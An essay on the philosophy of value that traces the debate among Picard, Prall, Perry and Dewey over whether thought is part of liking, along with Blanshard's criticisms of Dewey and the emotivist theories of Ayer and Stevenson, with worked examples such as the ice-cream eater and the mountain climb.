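In *Values, immediate and contributory, and their interrelation* (1920), Picard, who taught at Barnard College in New York, divides values into two kinds. A pen has contributory value because it is good for writing. A vase that someone admires has immediate value for that person, whether or not it is useful. Picard says that contributory values depend on the mind's ability to relate one thing to another, while immediate values depend on feeling and need no judgement. Something can have immediate value for a person who doesn't know that it does, just as a leopard can have spots without knowing it. For Picard, the judgement "the vase is beautiful" is separate from the feeling, and someone can make it sincerely without liking the vase.

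Picard nevertheless gives thought a large part in how feelings arise. A man who touches a hot stove in the dark feels pain, which is useful because it makes him pull his hand away. Almost at once he also feels dislike. Picard thinks this dislike is a different sort of feeling from the pain because it accompanies an idea, and the idea of a stove includes much that the man has learned from experience. On this account, most adult likes and dislikes are attitudes to things as we have come to think of them.

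But Picard also thinks that an attitude can outlast the thoughts that led to it. I may come to dislike a man after considering him in detail, including his disposition and even the colour of his hair. The next time I see him I feel the same dislike, although hardly any of those thoughts come back to me. If the attitude is the same without the thoughts, they seem never to have been part of it.

This is good evidence that a person can have an attitude without thinking about the reasons for it, but it doesn't show that the attitude no longer depends on them. Suppose I disliked the man because I thought he had cheated my sister, and I no longer think about this when I see him. If someone then proves to me that he never cheated her, I may stop disliking him, or I may go on disliking him out of habit. If I stop, my dislike still depended on the belief, even though I wasn't thinking about it. Perry's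 example of the lace and Picard's example of the man therefore don't conflict, because forgetting a reason is different from finding out that it was false.

Picard reports a conversation in which Dewey argued that there are no immediate truths. Even "It is green" depends on having compared colours, and checking it properly may require a physicist. Picard accepted this for judgements but not for feelings. This distinction is reasonable, because a feeling of admiration doesn't state anything a physicist could check. Still, someone who admires a vase for its glaze has also compared it with other vases, and Dewey came to think that such comparison enters into the admiration.

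Prall held the simplest of the three views, that a thing's value is its being liked. In *A Study in the Theory of Value*, Prall (1921) says that most people already believe this, but only vaguely and half-heartedly, because it sounds sentimental when stated. A cat values cream although it probably has no concept of cream and makes no judgements about it. In humans, thinking may lead to a liking, for instance by getting someone to go to a concert or notice the cellos, but the value begins with the liking. Prall defended the theory against Dewey in a 1923 paper, *In Defense of a Worthless Theory of Value*.

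So Prall treats thought mainly as a cause of liking, and Picard treats it as a preparation for liking. Perry treats it as a record of liking and, where the liking rests on a supposition, also as a condition of it. None of the three treats thought as part of the liking itself.

### The first judgement

Perry thinks most writers on value mistakenly treat the same state of mind as both what creates a value and how we know it. He bases this criticism on a point he credits to Moore, that a judgement cannot be its own object.

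1. A judgement is about something other than itself.
2. Suppose that a thing has value only because somebody has judged that it has value.
3. Then somebody must have been the first to judge that it has value.
4. That first judgement was about the thing's value, which, by step 2, consists in somebody's having judged the thing valuable.
5. Nobody had done so before, so the judgement could only have been about itself.
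6. Step 1 rules this out, so the first judgement had nothing to be about.
7. Step 2 is therefore false, and the thing must get its value from something other than the judgement that it has value.

Dewey wanted value judgements to be capable of error and said that experience tests them. He therefore could not avoid the problem by denying that they are about anything in the way step 1 requires, and treating them like the declaration that makes a banknote legal tender. Such a declaration cannot be mistaken about the note's status.

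The argument therefore succeeds against anyone who accepts step 2 as it stands, but it shows much less about whether thought is external to liking. The man who likes the lace believes that somebody made it by hand. His belief is about the lace, and would be even if the lace had no value, so it could be part of the liking that gives the lace its value without any circularity. The only thought the argument excludes from the liking is the judgement that the thing is valuable.

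Perry tries to keep the other thoughts out by separating liking the *Mona Lisa* from judging that Leonardo painted it. That judgement, he says, just "happens to condition the existence of a value". But parts that we can list separately may not be separable. We can list a tune's notes and then its rhythm, for example, but the same notes in another rhythm make a different tune.

### Dewey's replies

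In *Valuation and Experimental Knowledge* (1922) Dewey kept his account of practical judgement, on which people start to judge when their likings become doubtful or conflict, so even the first judgement is about likings they already have. Picard had supported his immediate values with the Latin tag that there is no disputing about tastes. Dewey replied that in most of the important crises of life tastes are the only things worth discussing. A woman with a job offer in another city can look up the salary and the rents in an afternoon, but she may need weeks to work out whether she would like living there and whether she likes her present friends enough to stay.

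This answers the argument, but if likings come first and give judgement its material, then Perry and Prall are right that people hold things dear before they judge them. Dewey can then deny only that holding something dear is enough for it to have value.

Dewey argued for this in *Values, Liking, and Thought* (1923), his answer to Prall. He agrees that there is no value without liking, but he holds that the liking that makes something a value has thought in it, so that it is a liking for a reason. We use the word "because" both for this kind of liking and for liking that only has a cause. At a dinner, a guest may like everyone at the table because he has had two glasses of wine. He may also like one of them, Anna, because she once stood up for his brother. When the wine wears off, his general goodwill fades, but he hasn't found out that he was wrong about anybody. If he learns that someone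 else stood up for his brother, he loses his reason for liking Anna. He may go on liking her, but he will need another reason or have to admit that he has none.

Perry's man with the lace also likes something for a reason, so Perry and Dewey agree that such likings exist. In Perry's account, the man likes the lace and also has a belief that sustains his liking. Dewey thinks the man likes handmade lace, and that the belief helps determine the object of his liking.

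This reply depends on the fact that a liking refers to an object, the "objective reference" in the title of Dewey's *Value, Objective Reference, and Criticism* (1925). If a liking were only a pleasant feeling, it would be a coincidence that it went with the picture and not with the radiator underneath. Because a liking is directed at something, it matters what the person takes that thing to be, and criticism can change this. For the listener who went off her pop song, harmony classes changed what she hears and reacts to when the tune jumps, as well as how strongly she feels.

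Dewey says much the same in *Experience and Nature*, published the same year. Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*, quotes Dewey's claim that the first experience of a thing as good is "dumb" and "formless", while later perceptions of it contain "at least a germ of critical reflection". Dewey adds that as soon as people start to talk about what they enjoy, they are already beginning to ask what caused it and what it will lead to.

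Eames complains that Dewey never makes clear when appraisal begins. Sometimes he says that enjoyment passes "insensibly" into appraisal, and sometimes that appraisal starts with a definite shock, when something has gone wrong. She thinks either answer causes trouble. If enjoying and appraising are quite separate, Dewey has to explain how a judgement can match an enjoyment that came before it, which is the realists' problem. If they differ only in degree, it is hard to say why everything isn't feeling, or why everything isn't thought. Dewey eventually settled on a difference of degree. In a 1949 footnote he admitted that some of his earlier writings had separated the two too sharply, and said they were phases of one development.

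That answer makes the disagreement with Prall smaller than it looked. If there is a germ of reflection in every enjoyment after the first, then nearly everything that adults like satisfies Dewey's condition, and he and Prall differ only about cats, babies and first tastes. But Dewey wanted criticism to give some likings an authority that others lack, and a germ of reflection cannot do that, because the reflection may be stupid. Thought can be part of a liking without having tested it, as when a snob loves a wine for its famous label or a man likes his new neighbour for belonging to the right church.

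### The novice and the connoisseur

Suppose two people stand in front of Titian's *Bacchus and Ariadne* in the National Gallery in London. One is a novice who has never looked hard at a painting. He loves the blue of the sky and the god leaping from his chariot. The other is a connoisseur who has studied Titian for thirty years. She loves how a diagonal separates the two lovers, set against the blue, from the brown and green crowd of revellers. Both stay for ten minutes and say they love the picture.

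On Perry's account, they seem to have the same attitude. Each is trying to keep looking, which is what Perry means by liking something present. Only the causes differ, just as wine can give one person the same headache that a bad pillow gives another. On Dewey's account, they have different attitudes, because she likes an arrangement that he hasn't noticed.

An obvious test is to show them both a doctored copy in which the sky is as blue as ever and Bacchus still leaps, but the crowd has spread across the canvas and the diagonal has gone. Suppose the novice likes it as much as before and the connoisseur doesn't like it at all. Perry would expect this result as much as Dewey would, because the change removes the cause of her liking and leaves the cause of his, so the test can't decide between them. If her liking faded after she learned that a later artist painted the crowd, that would be just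 as inconclusive.

A better test is to imagine a drug that gives the novice exactly the connoisseur's warmth and her wish to go on looking, but none of her thought, so that he still sees only a blue sky and a leaping god. If an attitude consists of that warmth and that wish, he now has hers. But if asked what he likes, he will point to the sky, and in the next room he will walk towards the brightest picture, while she stops at a drab one with the same composition as the first. Two people with headaches may differ only in how their headaches began, whereas the novice and the connoisseur differ now in what would satisfy or disappoint them.

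Dewey therefore has the better case, at least while the connoisseur still sees the arrangement. Perry's own account of liking supports Dewey. Perry says that liking is always directed towards an object, and that in cases like the lace we "construe" the object in a certain way and like it on that condition. If a person likes the object as construed, then two people who construe the canvas differently like different things. Perry could insist that the object is just the canvas, but then it would be hard to explain why learning a fact about its history can end the liking when the canvas hasn't changed.

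Picard's example shows the limit of Dewey's case. Suppose the connoisseur at eighty no longer notices the diagonal. She greets the picture as warmly as before, but she would greet the doctored copy just as warmly, and nothing anyone proved about the crowd would change that. Her thirty years of study explain how she came to like the picture, but they are no longer part of what she likes in it. So whether thought is an ingredient of a liking can vary from one person to another, and within one life. We have to look at what the liking responds to now, because how the person acquired it doesn't settle the matter.

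None of this shows that the connoisseur's liking gives the painting more value than the novice's. The thought in her liking is about a diagonal, not about whether the painting is good. Perry could admit that her attitude differs from the novice's and still hold that both attitudes give the painting value. To rank hers higher, Dewey needs a reason to trust likings that contain accurate observation, such as that they last better over many visits. Perry would readily accept that reason, since durability is one of the things he counts.

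### The word "value"

Part of the dispute is about how to use the word "value". Prall says that cream has value for the cat, while Dewey reserves "value" for something that involves thought, but they agree about what the cat does. Suppose we say that people and animals *prize* whatever they like, and that people *endorse* what they like for reasons that have stood up to examination. Then everyone can agree that the cat prizes the cream without endorsing it, that prizing comes first, and that endorsing requires thought. This description is compatible with Perry's argument about the first judgement, because people prize things before anybody examines them.

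Whether the connoisseur's thinking is part of her liking depends on facts about her, so the change of words doesn't settle it. The change also leaves open what to do when a person prizes something without endorsing it, or the reverse. The owner of the plaster statue prized it for thirty years, but for a false reason. His neighbour had a real marble statue and enjoyed it exactly as much. The two men did equally well if only enjoyment matters, but the neighbour did better if it also matters whether a person's reasons are true, even though neither man ever noticed a difference.

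## Dewey's mature theory of value, 1929 to 1939

The owner of the plaster statue never examined what he was enjoying, and Dewey thought most people treat most of what they value the same way. In *The Construction Of Good*, the tenth chapter of *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), he says beliefs about value are roughly where beliefs about nature were before the scientific revolution. Some people rely on eternal standards, which philosophers claim to know by reason and most believers by revelation. Others take whatever they enjoy to be good because they enjoy it.

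Dewey thinks the second view drives people back to the first. If liking a thing is enough to make it valuable, then knowing what is valuable doesn't help someone whose likings conflict, so she looks for an eternal standard. But eternal standards are too general to help her either. An architect can't design a house by contemplating a general ideal. Dewey suspects that people get definite advice from such standards only by reading into them whatever their own society already approves of.

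### The enjoyed and the enjoyable

Dewey's complaint against Perry and Prall is still that they count every satisfaction as a value, however it came about. He points to pairs of words that ordinary speakers distinguish, such as "enjoyed" and "enjoyable", "desired" and "desirable", and "satisfying" and "satisfactory". Saying that something satisfied a person reports a fact, much like saying that it was sweet, whereas calling it satisfactory means that it meets certain conditions and will go on meeting them. Someone who views a flat on a sunny Sunday may find it thoroughly satisfying, but whether it is satisfactory depends on the lorries at five in the morning and the damp in November. When she tells the agent that it will do, she is predicting how such things will turn out.

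Dewey's earlier comparison with food applies here, since a person may eat a berry that turns out not to be edible. He takes the method for finding such things out from experimental science. Science advanced, he says, when investigators stopped treating what they saw and felt as knowledge and began treating it as raw material. They varied the conditions and found out what each effect depended on, so they could produce it at will. People who wanted more heat and light than nature supplied got them by studying how heat and light occur, not by praising them. Dewey wants to treat enjoyments the same way. Until thought has intervened, they are only "problematic goods", and they become values when they return "in a changed form from intelligent behavior".

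Suppose a man has a wonderful evening with friends at a new restaurant. He puts it down to the food, goes back with a party of ten, and is bored. Thinking it over, he realises that the first time there were only four of them and nobody had to leave early. He now has what Dewey calls a conception of a value, but not yet a value. He then invites three friends round on a free Saturday and enjoys himself again. This enjoyment differs from the first because he knows what it depends on and can arrange another. Dewey adds that such an enjoyment feels well founded, which strengthens it, and that it leaves no bitter aftertaste.

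Dewey half acknowledges a weak point in the comparison with science when he cites Plato's observation that a physician may know how to heal a man without knowing whether it is better for him to be healed. In the same way, somebody may know how to produce an enjoyment that is not worth producing. Dewey's answer is to extend the inquiry to what the enjoyment leads to, but those consequences matter only because people like some of them and mind others. A physicist can check a feeling of warmth against a thermometer, whereas a person can check a liking only against other likings, her own or somebody else's.

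### Taste

Dewey does not expect people to conduct an inquiry every time they enjoy something. Someone with good taste or tact responds at once, and Dewey is willing to call the response an intuition, but he thinks it comes from a great deal of earlier thinking. For example, a nurse who has examined hundreds of children and later found out which were seriously ill may recognise a serious illness at a glance. Moore's school had nothing to examine behind an intuition. If Dewey is right, we can ask what experience it came from, and the nurse's experience gives us reason to trust her intuitions about sick children but not about wine.

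Dewey also uses taste to argue against the view that value is simply liking. Even people who hold that view say that some tastes are worth cultivating. Dewey replies that they have no grounds for saying so, because if value is only liking, one liking is as good as another. This argument works better against Prall than against Perry. Perry thought that likings differ in amount, so he could recommend a taste because it will bring more satisfactions over the years.

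### Must thought approve an enjoyment before it has value?

Dewey's chapter permits two readings of the claim that judgement constitutes value. On the strong reading, an enjoyment has value only if people have approved it on reflection, and their approval is part of what gives it value. On the weak reading, reflection helps people find out which enjoyments are worth having and how to get them, but the worth of those enjoyments depends on what they are like and what they lead to.

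Dewey often writes as if he meant the strong claim. He proposes "defining value by enjoyments which are the consequences of intelligent action", and says that value accompanies only likings that judgement has approved. But he also describes taste as an appreciation of "the real worth of likings and enjoyments", which suggests that the worth is there to be appreciated. He says that people lack the will to find out what is good even more than the will to pursue it. After arguing at length for the distinction between the enjoyed and the enjoyable, he calls it "a minor matter" whether we reserve the word "value" for things that judgement has approved, though he thinks it proper to do so.

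Two women walk home from work along the same canal. Both enjoy the walk, arrive rested and never have reason to regret it. One chose the canal after trying and comparing three routes. The other turned left by accident one evening and has gone that way ever since. On the strong reading, only the first woman's walk has value, which is hard to believe because nothing is wrong with the second woman's walk. She is worse off in one respect, because she won't know what to look for in another route if the council closes the towpath. Dewey can add that the first woman enjoys her walk more because she knows she chose well. That may be so, but her extra enjoyment takes nothing away from the second woman's walk.

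Dewey's comparison with food also favours the weak reading. A berry that nourishes people was edible before anyone tested it, and by the same reasoning the second woman's walk is satisfactory even though she has never asked whether it is. The comparison therefore counts against the strong claim, unless that claim is only a proposal about the word "value", in which case it is as minor as Dewey says.

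### Esteem and estimation

The weak reading also fits the textbook *Ethics*, which Dewey wrote with James Hayden Tufts. According to Frega and Levine, in *John Dewey's Ethical Theory* (2020), the two men published it in 1908 and rewrote nearly all of it for a second edition in 1932, for which Dewey wrote the chapters on ethical theory. The blog post *JOHN DEWEY, Part 2* (2015) reproduces a passage from the textbook on esteem and estimation, Dewey's other names for prizing and appraising. "We esteem before we estimate," he writes. We care about something first, and then experience makes us ask whether it is what we took it to be and whether its qualities justify our caring about it. He thinks everyone who grows up goes through this change.

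For example, a new employee may admire a manager for being frank, until he notices that she criticises people to their colleagues once they have left the room. He admired her for a quality that she lacks. This account is closer to Brentano's view that love can be correct or incorrect than to the chapter of 1929, where Dewey told people to ask what an enjoyment depends on and leads to. Here the question is whether the object deserves the attitude. The manager also has or lacks the qualities that would justify the admiration before the employee starts to judge her.

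Dewey thought of a character trait as a tendency to pursue certain ends, so he would not have accepted a sharp contrast between qualities and consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who laughs at the victims of a natural disaster. The laughter may add nothing to anyone's suffering, but Dewey can still condemn it, because taking pleasure in suffering typically leads to cruelty and each indulgence strengthens the habit. A critic might say that the laughter would be nasty even if it never led to anything. Dewey could allow that decent people detest it immediately, but he thinks they have to look at what such traits usually lead to in order to find out whether their detestation is warranted.

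### Desire as a plan

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), written partly against philosophers who thought that value judgements only express feelings, Dewey describes valuing in terms of what people do. McDonald, in *DEWEY’S THEORY OF VALUES*, quotes Dewey's remark that we measure how much a person values an end by the care he takes over the means to it, whatever he may say about how precious it is. By this measure, a man who says he treasures his mother's piano but keeps it in a damp garage doesn't value it much.

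Dewey now uses "desire" for a state that includes thought, which he calls a "union of prizing and appraising". A desire in this sense is closer to an intention or a plan than to a craving for a cigarette, which is not yet a desire. A desire contains an end-in-view, an aim that guides what a person does and that she can revise as she acts. When several desires fit together because someone has thought about how to satisfy them jointly, Dewey calls the result an interest.

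This leaves out much of what people would ordinarily call valuing. Brand Blanshard, a former pupil and later critic of Dewey, discusses one of Dewey's examples in *Instrumentalism*, a chapter of his *Reason and Goodness* (1961). A man hears that he has inherited a fortune and is delighted. Dewey says the man is enjoying the news, but there is no valuation yet, and so no value. Both come when he starts to want something done with the money and has to ask what. In *Educational Values* Dewey had allowed that a symphony has value for a man while he is merely enjoying it, so by 1939 he had narrowed his use of the word "value".

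### From habit to a changed liking

Elizabeth Anderson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Dewey's ethics, uses the example of a lactose-intolerant person who eats ice cream to show how prizing and appraising combine. The version below adds some details.

The woman eats a bowl of ice cream most evenings out of habit. She likes it and has never asked whether she should. Then she begins to get stomach aches, which disrupt the habit, but she doesn't know what is causing them. She might blame stress, or the coffee she drinks after dinner. She gives up coffee for a week, but the aches continue. When she gives up ice cream for a week, they stop, and they return when she starts eating it again. Now that she knows what the problem is, she can ask what to do about it.

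She could give up ice cream, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind, and she first imagines trying each one. The pills may have side effects, and she would have to remember to carry them. The lactose-free kind may taste of nothing. At this stage her judgement is a hypothesis with three parts: that the lactose-free kind won't give her a stomach ache, that she will like the taste, and that she will be happier with it than with the pills. She buys a tub and finds that the first two parts are true. Unlike someone deciding whom to marry, she can test the third part too, by taking pills with ordinary ice cream the following week.

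By the end, both what she wants and how she wants it have changed. At the beginning she just went to the freezer. Now she looks for a particular kind of ice cream and can say why, and when she sees the ordinary kind she thinks of it as the one that makes her ill. According to Frega and Levine, a chapter by Federico Lijoi finds in the 1932 *Ethics* a distinction between inhibiting a desire and transforming it. The woman would have inhibited her desire if she still longed for her old brand and resisted it by willpower, but she has transformed it if the old brand no longer tempts her. If the lactose-free kind goes up in price or turns out to contain something else that disagrees with her, she will have to start again.

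### What makes a liking more reliable

For Dewey, prizing is neither true nor false, so the woman made no mistake in liking ice cream. Her new liking can still be more reliable than the old one, in the sense that it more often leads her to something she is glad of afterwards. Suppose that in her first month she ate ice cream on 20 evenings and later regretted it on 12 of them. After the change, she eats it on 20 evenings and regrets it once. Her desire also includes beliefs, for instance that this kind won't make her ill, and these are true or false in the ordinary way.

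A good record could still be the result of luck or of never looking closely. Anderson therefore requires more of a connoisseur, who must have enough experience of similar things to be justifiably confident that nothing she has yet to learn about the object, or about the effects of liking it, would put her off. A reliable liking, in Anderson's sense, would survive a deliberate search for reasons to give it up. A prejudice can last a lifetime without meeting this standard, because its owner avoids whatever might disturb it. Nobody can be certain of having a reliable liking, since there is always more to learn, and Dewey accepts this.

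The woman's regrets are also likings and dislikings, and the score depends on them. If she stopped minding stomach aches, ordinary ice cream would score much higher. The same problem arose with the man who does cruel things until he no longer feels any sympathy, and then regrets nothing. The 1932 *Ethics* contains a partial answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey thought that before we endorse a desire we should ask whether we, or an impartial observer, could approve of a person who had it. The callous man fails this test even if he is content. But the observer's approval is also an attitude with its own origins, so one can ask how reliable it is, and Dewey offers no final check that would end such questions.

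### Means, ends and roast pork

The ice-cream eater reconsidered what she wanted because of what came with it. In *Theory of Valuation*, Dewey says people should treat every end this way. They don't fully know what they are aiming at until they know what reaching it involves, so they should not fix the end first and then look for the easiest way to reach it. In Anderson's example, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and a bear on the other side looks hungry. She decides that getting to the lake is less attractive than she had thought.

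Valuing something for its own sake can also affect how well we use it as a means. Dewey had argued in *Educational Values* that pupils should at some point enjoy arithmetic for its own sake, because those who never do will miss some of its usefulness when they need it as a tool.

This sounds like good advice, but Dewey draws a stronger conclusion from it, denying that there are "ends having value apart from the valuation of the means". He supports this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the origin of roast pork. A house in China burns down with pigs inside, people discover how good the pigs taste, and they keep building houses with pigs in them and burning them down to get more. Dewey says this would not be absurd if ends had value independently of the means.

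Blanshard found this "astonishing reasoning". He could give the pleasure of roast pork some value without considering how to get any, and this did not commit him to burning down houses. Simple arithmetic supports him. If a pork dinner is worth 5 and a house is worth 500, burning the house for the dinner is absurd because it brings a net loss of 495, but the dinner is still worth 5. Lamb's villagers go wrong by ignoring the loss of the house, and their story does not show that this loss changes what the pork is worth.

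Blanshard's own example is the view from the tower on top of Burke Mountain in Vermont, which stretches from the White Mountains to the Green Mountains. Suppose he climbs up on Wednesday, and a friend drives him up on Thursday. If Dewey were right, the view ought to have a different value on each day, but surely it has the same value on both. Blanshard thinks he can weigh the view against the effort of the climb on one day and the ease of the drive on the other *because* its value stays the same. Whether to go up this afternoon depends on the climb and the weather, but one can also ask whether such a view is worth having in itself. Blanshard accuses Dewey of refusing to recognise that this is a perfectly good question. Dewey thought it wasn't a real question because no action could settle it.

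### When the cost changes the end

Blanshard is right about the view, but people don't always climb mountains for the view. A second walker might hate climbing as much as he does and care little for scenery, but want to have reached the top by her own efforts. The invented numbers below compare the two.

| Walker and route | Worth of being at the top | Cost of getting there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
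| Blanshard, on foot | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Blanshard, by car | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Second walker, on foot | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Second walker, by car | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Blanshard's values simply add up. The top is worth 10 to him however he gets there, so he does better to take the car. The second walker is right to walk, because being at the top is worth 12 to her if she has climbed and only 2 if she hasn't. If it were worth the same to her by either route, she would also do better to take the car, since driving takes less effort. The means can also spoil an end. If one of Lamb's villagers learned that a family had died in the fire, he might be unable to eat the pork. The dinner itself would then have lost its value, quite apart from the destruction of the house.

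Blanshard could say that the second walker has two ends, a view worth 2 by any route and an achievement worth 10. Each then has a fixed value, and the sums work as before. This redescription is fair, but we cannot describe the achievement without mentioning the climb. Dewey is therefore right about many ends, including winning a race honestly and paying off a debt with one's own earnings, but wrong to make the same claim about all ends.

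When Dewey turned to politics, he may not have believed his own claim that ends have no value apart from their means. Blanshard quotes a Professor Mitchell's remark that Dewey was no better able than Plato to show how to bring about the arrangements he hoped for, such as industrial democracy alongside private enterprise. Dewey evidently thought these arrangements worth having before he knew how to achieve them. McDonald argues that Dewey refined the idea of intrinsic value and never abandoned it. On this reading, the satisfaction that completes an activity is good in itself, but it is only one of several considerations in deciding what to do. Sweets, for instance, give real enjoyment but also rot the teeth. This doctrine is more plausible than the one Blanshard attacked, and he could accept most of it, but it is hard to reconcile with Dewey's flat denial that ends have value apart from their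 means.

### Is it circular?

Blanshard also charges Dewey with circular reasoning. If the values of the end and the means depend on each other, we can't find either until we have found the other, so we can never find or compare them.

Mutual dependence doesn't always have this result. Suppose that for a third walker the summit is worth 8 to begin with, but she enjoys it less if the climb has worn her out, and every point of unpleasantness in the climb takes half a point off the summit. The climb is worth −7 to begin with, but looking forward to the summit cheers her up, and every point that the summit is worth adds half a point to the climb. Write *s* for the final worth of the summit and *c* for the final worth of the climb:

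*s* = 8 + ½*c*

*c* = −7 + ½*s*

The values of the climb and the summit depend on each other, but only one pair of numbers satisfies both equations. Substituting the first equation into the second gives *c* = −7 + 4 + ¼*c*, so ¾*c* = −3. The climb is worth −4, the summit is worth 6, and the trip is worth 2.

She can find these values without algebra by starting from her first impression of the climb, −7, which makes the summit worth 4.5. With 4.5 to look forward to, the climb is worth −4.75, and this raises the summit to about 5.6. The corrections get smaller with each pass, and the values settle at 6 for the summit and −4 for the climb. Someone who thinks about a plan, then its drawbacks, then the plan again in light of them is doing something similar without numbers.

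This works only because the equations contain the constants 8 and −7. Without them, *s* would be half of *c* and *c* would be half of *s*. The only solution would be zero for both, so neither the summit nor the climb would be worth anything. If each were equal to the other, any number would satisfy the equations, and nothing could determine which was correct. Blanshard's charge is correct about a theory in which ends and means get *all* their value from one another.

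Dewey can take the starting numbers from the likings and dislikings that people bring to a decision before they have judged anything. He would insist that these numbers are provisional and that another day's experience may turn the 8 into a 5. But the 8 doesn't come from the climb, and it is what Blanshard means by the summit's value in itself. Dewey can escape the circle only by granting that ends have some worth apart from the means to them, even if that worth is open to revision.

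### Other ways of outgrowing a liking

Blanshard agreed with Dewey that seeing a thing in new relations can change how much we value it, but he thought Dewey had concentrated on the wrong relations. The garden where a man played as a child seems smaller and less mysterious when he returns in middle age, because he now sees it against a much larger world. Blanshard says people outgrow comic strips and westerns in the same way, when they know enough about human beings to find the characters false. He also quotes John Henry Newman on schoolboys who memorise lines of Homer and Horace, think them very fine but no better or worse than a hundred others, and find decades later that the same lines pierce them.

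None of these people investigated the causes or effects of a liking. The man may not have thought about the garden for thirty years, and the change can surprise him. Similarly, the listener stopped liking her pop song because she had heard its key change in many other songs, and she never asked what would come of liking this one. Dewey's remarks on taste allow for such changes, since he says that taste draws on accumulated experience. His official statement, that judgements of value are about the conditions and results of what we experience, describes them much less well.

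However, Dewey can at least say how an attitude might fail. The ice-cream eater will know she chose badly if her stomach aches return. It is harder to say what would show the man that he was wrong about the garden. He may have gained a sense of proportion or lost a child's ability to find a garden mysterious, and he cannot tell which from knowing more of the world.

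## Emotivism and Dewey's critics, 1936 to 1961

If nothing could show the man that he was wrong about the garden, perhaps there was nothing for him to be wrong about. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the English philosopher A. J. Ayer reached this conclusion about every judgement of value. He had adopted the logical positivists' doctrine, developed in Vienna, that a sentence can be true or false only if observation could in principle confirm it, or if either the sentence or its denial is a contradiction. "Pleasure is good" seems to pass neither test. We can't see or hear the goodness of a pleasure, and people who have denied that pleasure is good were not contradicting themselves.

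Ayer's best-known example is "You acted wrongly in stealing that money". He thinks this states only that the person stole the money, and that "wrongly", like a horrified tone of voice, shows how the speaker feels without adding anything that could be true or false. Blanshard discusses the theory in *Emotivism*, the chapter after his criticism of Dewey, and mentions that it came to be known as the Boo-Hurrah theory of ethics.

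Ayer's theory differs from Prall's view that a thing's value is its being liked. A guest who says "I like this soup" makes a statement about herself, which is false if she is only being polite. For Ayer, saying "this soup is good" is more like smacking one's lips, which can be insincere but not false.

Blanshard rejects emotivism but grants that feeling influences value judgements in a way that it does not influence science. Nobody would try to change a chemist's mind about what sugar is made of by appealing to his emotions. But a man who detests his neighbour can hardly help thinking him detestable, and will probably think better of him if he comes to like him. Ayer can explain this easily, since he thinks a value judgement only expresses feeling, but he has to give up most of the claim that reflection can refine what we value. If reflection shows a speaker that nobody stole the money, his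 horror will probably disappear, but on Ayer's view the horror was never accurate or inaccurate.

### Dewey on crying for help

Dewey discusses Ayer's example in *Theory of Valuation* (1939), beginning with a baby's cry. At first the baby cries as it might sneeze, without telling anyone anything. An adult who hears it takes it as a sign of hunger and brings food. Eventually the baby learns that crying brings food and cries to get it. By then the cry is a way of dealing with other people, and it depends on an expectation that may prove wrong.

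Dewey says much the same about an adult who shouts "Help!" The shout implies that something bad is about to happen, that the person can't cope alone, and that things will improve if somebody comes. Bystanders can check all of this. Dewey concludes that people who exclaim to influence others are comparing the present situation with a better one, which makes the exclamation part of a valuation. As Eames puts it, he thought that emotive theories isolate a piece of behaviour from its causes and consequences.

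This is a good account of why people exclaim, but Ayer could accept it. If a swimmer shouts "Help!" while standing in two feet of water, he is wrong about the depth, but we wouldn't call "Help!" false. Ayer also allows that people who condemn a theft have beliefs about it. He asks what remains of the condemnation when everyone agrees on those beliefs.

Dewey seems to answer that only more facts remain. In a remark Blanshard quotes in *Instrumentalism*, Dewey says that propositions about valuations are about values only in the way that propositions about potatoes are about potatoes. But a botanist can describe potatoes without recommending them, and an observer can likewise record that the swimmer wants to get out of the water without saying whether he should.

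### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson developed emotivism into a theory of how people argue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he had worked closely with Perry at Harvard. Yale denied him tenure after he published *Ethics and Language* (1944), apparently because he concluded in the book that some ethical disputes may be impossible to settle by reasoning.

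Stevenson distinguishes disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. A couple disagree in belief if one of them thinks their anniversary is in June and the other thinks it is in July. They can't both be right, and the marriage certificate will settle it. Two friends who want to have dinner together disagree in attitude if one wants a restaurant with music and the other wants a quiet one. Even if they agree on every fact about both restaurants, they will still disagree until they want to go to the same place.

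Most disputes about value involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. When a union asks for higher wages, it may disagree with the company about the cost of living and about how much the company earns. The dispute would continue if the two sides agreed on these facts but the company still opposed the rise, and it would end if the company came to favour the rise, even if they still disagreed about the cost of living. Stevenson concludes that disagreement in attitude is what makes it a dispute about value.

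On Stevenson's simplest model, "This is good" means roughly "I approve of this; do so as well". He knew this was too blunt, since people who call something good are often inviting a discussion. In his *Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), he thought a question about goodness and its clearer replacement were identical only in the sense in which a child is identical with the man he later becomes. But he insisted that any adequate account must explain what he called the magnetism of "good", by which he meant that people who recognise something as good become more inclined to act in its favour. If someone could know that a holiday satisfied a philosopher's definition of "good" and be no more inclined to go on it, Stevenson would conclude that the definition had left something out.

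### How reasons change attitudes

Stevenson counts as a reason any statement of fact that a speaker thinks likely to alter someone's attitude. Suppose a man who dislikes taxes that fall mainly on the poor supports a new tax because he believes it will fall mainly on the rich. When somebody shows him that it won't, he turns against the tax. His sister has never thought about who will pay, so the news contradicts nothing she believed, but she turns against the tax too because she cares about such things. In both cases a belief has caused a change of attitude, much as coffee keeps susceptible people awake.

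Stevenson's view allows much of what supporters of the refinement claim want. Facts can change attitudes, and an attitude that has already met most of the relevant facts is less likely to change again. People who have the same more basic attitudes may come to agree once they know the same facts. Stevenson also allows for fallibility. On his account, when someone says that many things he approves of may not be right, he is showing that he is prepared to change his mind if he meets considerations that ought to change it.

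But Stevenson has no neutral standard for calling the later attitude more correct than the earlier one. His colleague Richard Brandt imagined a man who turns against socialised medicine because he realises that his favourite club will throw him out if he speaks up for it. This belief changed his attitude, so on Stevenson's account it seems to be as good a reason as any other. Stevenson replied that to call the man's reason irrelevant is to say that it ought not to influence him, which is itself a value judgement. He could make that judgement as readily as Brandt, but he did not consider it part of his task, which was to understand how people argue.

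The reply is consistent, and it shows what the causal account leaves out. The listener can say that her harmony classes improved her taste, but in saying so she expresses approval of forming taste through classes. A friend who thinks that schooling ruins people's ears expresses the opposite attitude. They may agree about every chord in the song and about how each of them formed their opinions, and nothing guarantees that learning more facts would resolve their disagreement.

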